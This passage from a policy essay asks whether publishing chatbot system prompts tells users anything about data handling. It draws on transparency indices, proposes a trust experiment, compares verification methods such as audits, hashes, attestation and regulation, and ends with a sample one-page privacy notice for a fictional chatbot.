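Some people may expect system prompts to tell them how their data is handled, or to protect it. In the survey by Neumann and colleagues, participants saw examples of instructions on compliance, safety and security, and divided 100 points among seven possible benefits. They gave an average of 24.7 points to stronger privacy and data protection, the most for any benefit on any topic. An even split would have given it about 14. One participant wanted to see prompts "when the AI handles sensitive data". But the researchers offered privacy as one of the options, and some instructions do protect it, so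 this is weak evidence that people misunderstand what prompts do.

Companies that publish their prompts have so far differed in how carefully they handle data. Anthropic and xAI both published prompts, but Grok sent trackers much more content from users' chats than Claude did. There is still some reason to expect open prompts to go with careful data handling, since a company that is open about one thing might tend to be open about others.

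An experiment to test for misplaced trust would be fairly simple. Researchers would describe the same fictional chatbot to everyone, without mentioning its data practices, and randomly assign participants to one of five groups:

1. The first group sees only the description.
2. The second also reads one line stating that the company publishes its system prompt.
3. The third reads the prompt itself.
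4. The fourth reads the prompt with a note that it doesn't cover what the company does with users' data.
5. The fifth reads an equally long company document on an unrelated subject, such as energy use.

All participants would then answer questions about whether the company trains on chats, how long it keeps them and whether it sends anything to advertisers. Each question would include the option "I can't tell from this", which would be the correct answer in every group. They would also rate how much they trust the company with their data, and decide whether to type a real question about their health into the chatbot.

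If people in the third group guessed more favourably than those in the first, the prompt would be creating trust it doesn't justify. The fifth group would show whether any long document has the same effect. The second group may be the most realistic, because most users will hear that a company publishes its prompts but never open one.

The study would need far more people than the 80 whom Karny and colleagues recruited. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in trust as large as the one they found, it would need about 75 people in each group. An effect less than half that size would still matter for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, and detecting it would take nearly 400 people per group, or about 2,000 in all. If the note given to the fourth group removed the extra trust, companies could fix the problem by adding one sentence to the page where they publish their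 prompts.

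## How can outsiders check what companies disclose?

Most users will never open a system prompt or a privacy policy, so they depend on researchers, journalists and regulators to read these documents and check whether they are true. Two groups already grade AI companies on what they disclose. The grades don't show whether a disclosure is true, but outsiders can use them as a rough test of whether companies that publish their prompts are also open about data.

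### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators concern what went into the company's main model, such as training data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after release. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion and then let the companies respond. IBM scored 95, the average was about 41, and xAI and the image company Midjourney had the lowest score, 14 each.

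Only one of the 100 points is for a system prompt. A company earns it by disclosing the default prompt for at least one of the channels through which people use the model, so a published prompt that covers only some chats can qualify. Three other points concern customers' data:

- which of the company's own products supply user data for training
- how the company tells the users of those products about this
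- what its policy is on retention and deletion, including how soon a deletion affects the trained model

No indicator covers trackers or the people who read users' chats.

The researchers applied these standards strictly. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which houses the index, publishes the reasons for each score. According to its *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic earned the point for notifying users but missed the other two. It had disclosed that it trained on data from Claude users who opted in, but not which products this covered. It had promised to delete a conversation from its storage within 30 days of the user deleting it, but had not made clear how quickly deletions reach the model.

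OpenAI, which publishes no prompt for ChatGPT, did at least as well on these three points about customers' data, because it earned the one for retention. xAI earned none of the three. OpenAI was less forthcoming about training data in general. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives it no point for describing how it acquires data, although OpenAI disclosed that users provide some of it. Wan and colleagues add that the privacy policies of xAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Alibaba don't disclose whether the company removes a user's data from its training data when the user asks for deletion.

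A point in the index shows that a company disclosed something, not that the disclosure is true. Disclosures are also hard to find. Six companies submitted no report, so the researchers searched for their disclosures by hand and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found information on 13 indicators per company that the researchers had missed, but missed information on eight that they had found. Ordinary users probably overlook far more than these specialists did.

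### Open prompts and open data

For the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, a panel of seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators and graded each company in six areas. System prompts are one of ten indicators under "information sharing", and user privacy is one of nine under "current harms". The experts graded whole areas and each chose how to weight the indicators, so there is no separate grade for privacy. "Current harms" also includes military use and the handling of safety incidents, so a bad grade in that area may have little to do with privacy.

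The table covers the eight companies in both indices.

| Company | Publishes chat prompts | Transparency index 2025: total | Transparency index 2025: acquisition of training data | Safety index 2026: information sharing | Safety index 2026: current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 46 | 25% | B+ | B- |
| xAI | Yes | 14 | 0% | D | F |
| Google | No | 41 | 33% | B- | C |
| OpenAI | No | 35 | 8% | B- | C |
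| DeepSeek | No | 32 | 17% | D- | D- |
| Meta | No | 31 | 33% | D+ | D- |
| Alibaba | No | 26 | 17% | D | C- |
| Mistral | No | 18 | 0% | D- | F |

The two companies that publish prompts average 30 points in the transparency index, and the other six average 30.5. On how companies acquire training data, the averages are 12.5 and 18 per cent, so a user who knew only that a company published its prompts could have predicted almost nothing about its openness on data. In the safety index, Anthropic has the best grade in both areas, while xAI shares the worst grade for current harms with Mistral.

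Eight companies are far too few to rule out a modest link. Even if Anthropic and xAI had taken the top two places, there would have been a one in 28 chance of that happening at random. The comparison may also be unfair to them, because both left the researchers to compile their reports, and companies that did so scored about half as much as those that wrote their own. This problem is growing, since the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

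IBM and AI21 Labs, which aren't in the table, are evidence to the contrary. They also earned the point for a system prompt, and they scored 95 and 66 overall. But both sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information than consumers do, partly because they take on some of a model's risks. That could explain why these companies disclose more in general, including their prompts.

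### Five ways to check a disclosure

AISPA, a proposal by Lin and colleagues, would have auditors review prompts confidentially. A prompt that passed could earn a public certificate, and one that failed would be returned with a detailed report and advice on how to fix it. Auditors could confirm that a prompt contains no instruction to, say, conceal the use of personal information, but the text alone would not show whether the company deployed it or how long a server keeps chats. Most of the work would be skilled reading, which would have to be repeated as prompts change. xAI has edited a Grok prompt several times in one week, so a certificate could be out of date within a day.

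A company could make such audits more useful by publishing a hash of its prompt, a short code that software computes from a text and that changes if anyone alters a single character. The company would publish a new hash whenever it changed the prompt, which would cost almost nothing. Nobody could work out the prompt from the hash, but an auditor or a court that later obtained the prompt could check that it matched the hash. A dishonest company could still publish the hash of one prompt and deploy another, but it would leave a dated record of a false claim.

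Under automatic publication, which Willison recommended to xAI, the program that sends a new prompt to the servers would also post it on a public page. This would prevent accidental lapses but not deliberate deception, because the company controls the program. Users can partly check the published prompt by extracting the prompt from the chatbot. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a company really used the training data it disclosed from whether it disclosed all the data it used. This distinction applies equally well to prompts. An extracted prompt that matches the published one is good evidence that the company used what it published. It is much weaker evidence that the company published everything it used, because the user may have failed to extract the rest.

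A company could publish its retention settings in the same way, since these are also lines in a file. Outsiders would then know when the software is supposed to delete chats, though not whether every copy is gone. Publishing takes little engineering work, but somebody has to read the files. When xAI released the code of its coding agent, Grok Build, Willison counted 844,530 lines. He also noted that xAI had released it all at once, without earlier versions, so readers could see the current prompt but not how it had changed.

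Cryptographic proof could give a user evidence before she types anything. The usual technique is remote attestation:

1. The company publishes the software that its servers will run, including the system prompt, along with a hash of the whole package.
2. When a server starts, a security chip computes the hash of the software actually loaded and signs it with a key that the company can't copy.
3. The user's app checks the signature and compares the hash with the published one.
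4. If they differ, the app refuses to send the message.

Apple uses a form of attestation in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some of its AI features. Attestation can prove that a server runs the published prompt, provided the prompt is part of what the chip measures. It is even more useful for checking how a server handles data. If experts read the software and find no code that stores messages, users have strong evidence that the server keeps none. But the proof covers only that server, so a tracker on the chatbot's web page could still collect the chat's title. Researchers with physical access have also extracted keys from some kinds of secure hardware.

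Attestation is also the most burdensome of the five methods for a company. The company has to rebuild its service, open its server software to inspection, and give up many of the logs it uses to find faults and abuse. A company that wants to train on its users' chats has little reason to do any of this.

Researchers can measure traffic without the company's cooperation, and the IMDEA team's tests showed that this can reveal which trackers receive a chat's title or link. It reveals almost nothing about a chatbot's instructions, because the company usually adds the prompt on its own servers. Coding agents can be an exception, since some send the prompt from the user's computer, where the user can read it. A small team can run traffic tests but has to repeat them whenever the company updates its website or app. The tests also can't show what happens to data after it reaches the company's servers.

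Regulators can in principle check everything, including old versions of a prompt, deletion logs, training datasets and contracts with advertisers. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand information and enter a company's premises. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain, among other things, how their companion chatbots use and share personal information from conversations. Courts can examine prompts too. Lin and colleagues cite a Shanghai court that sentenced two developers to prison after finding that they had written and modified system prompts to get around their companion app's ethical limits.

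These powers are slow and expensive to use. An investigation can take years, few regulators have enough technical staff, and the public may see only a summary. It would make sense for regulators to concentrate on retention and training, which hardly anyone else can check. Automatic publication and traffic tests could cover much of the rest for far less money.

### The three gaps

Even a true disclosure can achieve nothing. Shen and colleagues studied laws that require companies to describe their training data, and they identify three ways these laws fall short. In the specification gap, the law doesn't ask for the information that would achieve its goal. In the enforcement gap, the law requires disclosure, but nobody makes companies disclose accurately. In the impact gap, the information doesn't change what companies do or what the public understands.

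xAI's first summary of training data under the EU's AI Act, which covers Grok 4.5, is a good example of the specification gap. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, reports that xAI chose the largest size band for text, images, audio and video, and ticked all six categories of data source. He adds that these bands often group very different models together. Even with the form filled in, a Grok user still can't tell whether her chats are in the data.

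To answer her, a company would have to offer what Shen and colleagues call membership access, which would let her submit a text and learn whether the training data contains it. They point out that this works only if the text is long and distinctive enough. Thousands of people have probably typed "pregnancy test near me", so a "yes" would not show that the company had trained on her message.

When a company publishes a prompt, the size of the specification gap depends on the company's stated goal. If Anthropic wants to show when it changed Claude's default instructions, a dated prompt is nearly enough, although it covers only some versions. xAI's goal of strengthening trust in Grok as a truth-seeking AI requires far more, including tests of Grok's answers. If the goal were to inform users about data, no improvement to the prompt would be enough.

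Companies that publish their prompts face very little enforcement. xAI promised to keep its published prompts up to date and then apparently stopped updating them, and so far the only visible consequence has been some criticism. Publishing prompts has still influenced companies. A few attentive readers have repeatedly found faults in Grok's instructions, and xAI has changed them within days. There is much less evidence that publishing prompts has affected public understanding.

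The law specifies in detail what privacy policies must contain and backs those requirements with large fines. It still leaves gaps, because it sometimes lets companies list categories of data recipients instead of naming them, or give the criteria for deciding how long they keep data instead of the actual period.

Fines also matter less if nobody can detect a false statement. Shen and colleagues explain that a model can memorise a text without repeating it, and that questioning it cannot reveal whether the people in its training data consented. They expect that consumers, data workers or suppliers who know a company's account is wrong may have to push for such claims to be checked. Similarly, anyone can read Grok Build's software, but outsiders have to take xAI's word for the deletion it promised.

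The impact gap for privacy policies is wide because people don't read them and rarely change default settings. Companies might narrow it by publishing results as well as rules. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed that AI companies regularly report how often their products give harmful answers. They argued that this was affordable because a company could estimate the numbers from a small sample of chats. Similar statistics on access to user data would be easier to produce, since a company can count the chats its staff opened without judging the answers.

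### A one-page notice

A company could publish its instructions and its data practices on one page. The first two columns below show a sample notice for an imaginary chatbot called Juniper. The third column, which would not be part of the notice, lists who could check each statement.

| Subject | The company's statement | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | We publish every version of Juniper's system prompt, with tool descriptions. We withhold one 90-word passage about weapons. | Users who extract the prompt, in part. An auditor for the withheld passage |
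| Last change | 3 December 2026. Our software posts each change when it takes effect. | An auditor with access to the servers |
| Facts about you in the prompt | Your first name, your city and your saved memories. You can see your own copy in Settings. | The user, in part |
| Who receives your chats | Northfield Hosting stores them for us. No advertiser or analytics company receives your messages, chat titles or links. | Researchers who record traffic, except for data that servers forward |
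| How long we keep them | Until you delete them, then 30 more days. If our safety software flags a chat, we keep it for two years. | Regulators |
| Who reads them | Trained staff, for safety only. They opened 1 in 40,000 chats last quarter. | Regulators, or staff who speak out |
| Training | Off unless you turn it on. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future models but does not change existing ones. | Regulators |
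| Under-18s | We never train on their chats. We estimate age and sometimes get it wrong. | Regulators, in part |
| What this page leaves out | Training also shapes Juniper's answers. See our model specification. | Researchers who test the answers |

The notice closes much of the specification gap. The woman who asked about pregnancy tests can see that advertisers won't learn of her question, that the company will delete her chat 30 days after she deletes it, and that it won't train on the chat unless she agrees. The company would probably earn most of the transparency index's four points on prompts and customers' data. But the notice doesn't mention that Juniper has to send her city to a map service if it looks up nearby pharmacies. The company could add a row for tools, but a product with 20 tools would need a longer table behind a link. That would bring back a milder form of Nissenbaum's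 dilemma between short notices and complete ones.

Juniper's notice is easier to enforce mainly because its statements are definite. A regulator can prove that "no advertiser" is false far more easily than "we may share data with partners". For the same reason, few companies would volunteer to publish such a notice, and a law would probably have to require it. Even then, a dishonest company could copy the notice word for word, and only a regulator or an insider could expose false statements about retention, staff access or training. Shen and colleagues compare data disclosures with nutrition labels, which also have enforcement problems. But a food inspector can buy a packet and test it, while nobody can test from outside how long a server keeps a chat.

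The notice's impact is the hardest part to predict. Its roughly 170 words take about 40 seconds to read, which is less time than people spent on the NameDrop policy if they opened it. Most people never opened that policy, so the company should show the notice before the first message instead of putting it behind a link. The effect on companies might be larger than the effect on users. If every chatbot's notice had the same nine rows, a journalist could compare them in an afternoon, and a company whose staff opened one chat in 50 would have to publish that number even if a competitor's was one in 40,000. Researchers could measure the effect on users by adding a sixth group to the proposed trust experiment and showing it this notice instead of the prompt.
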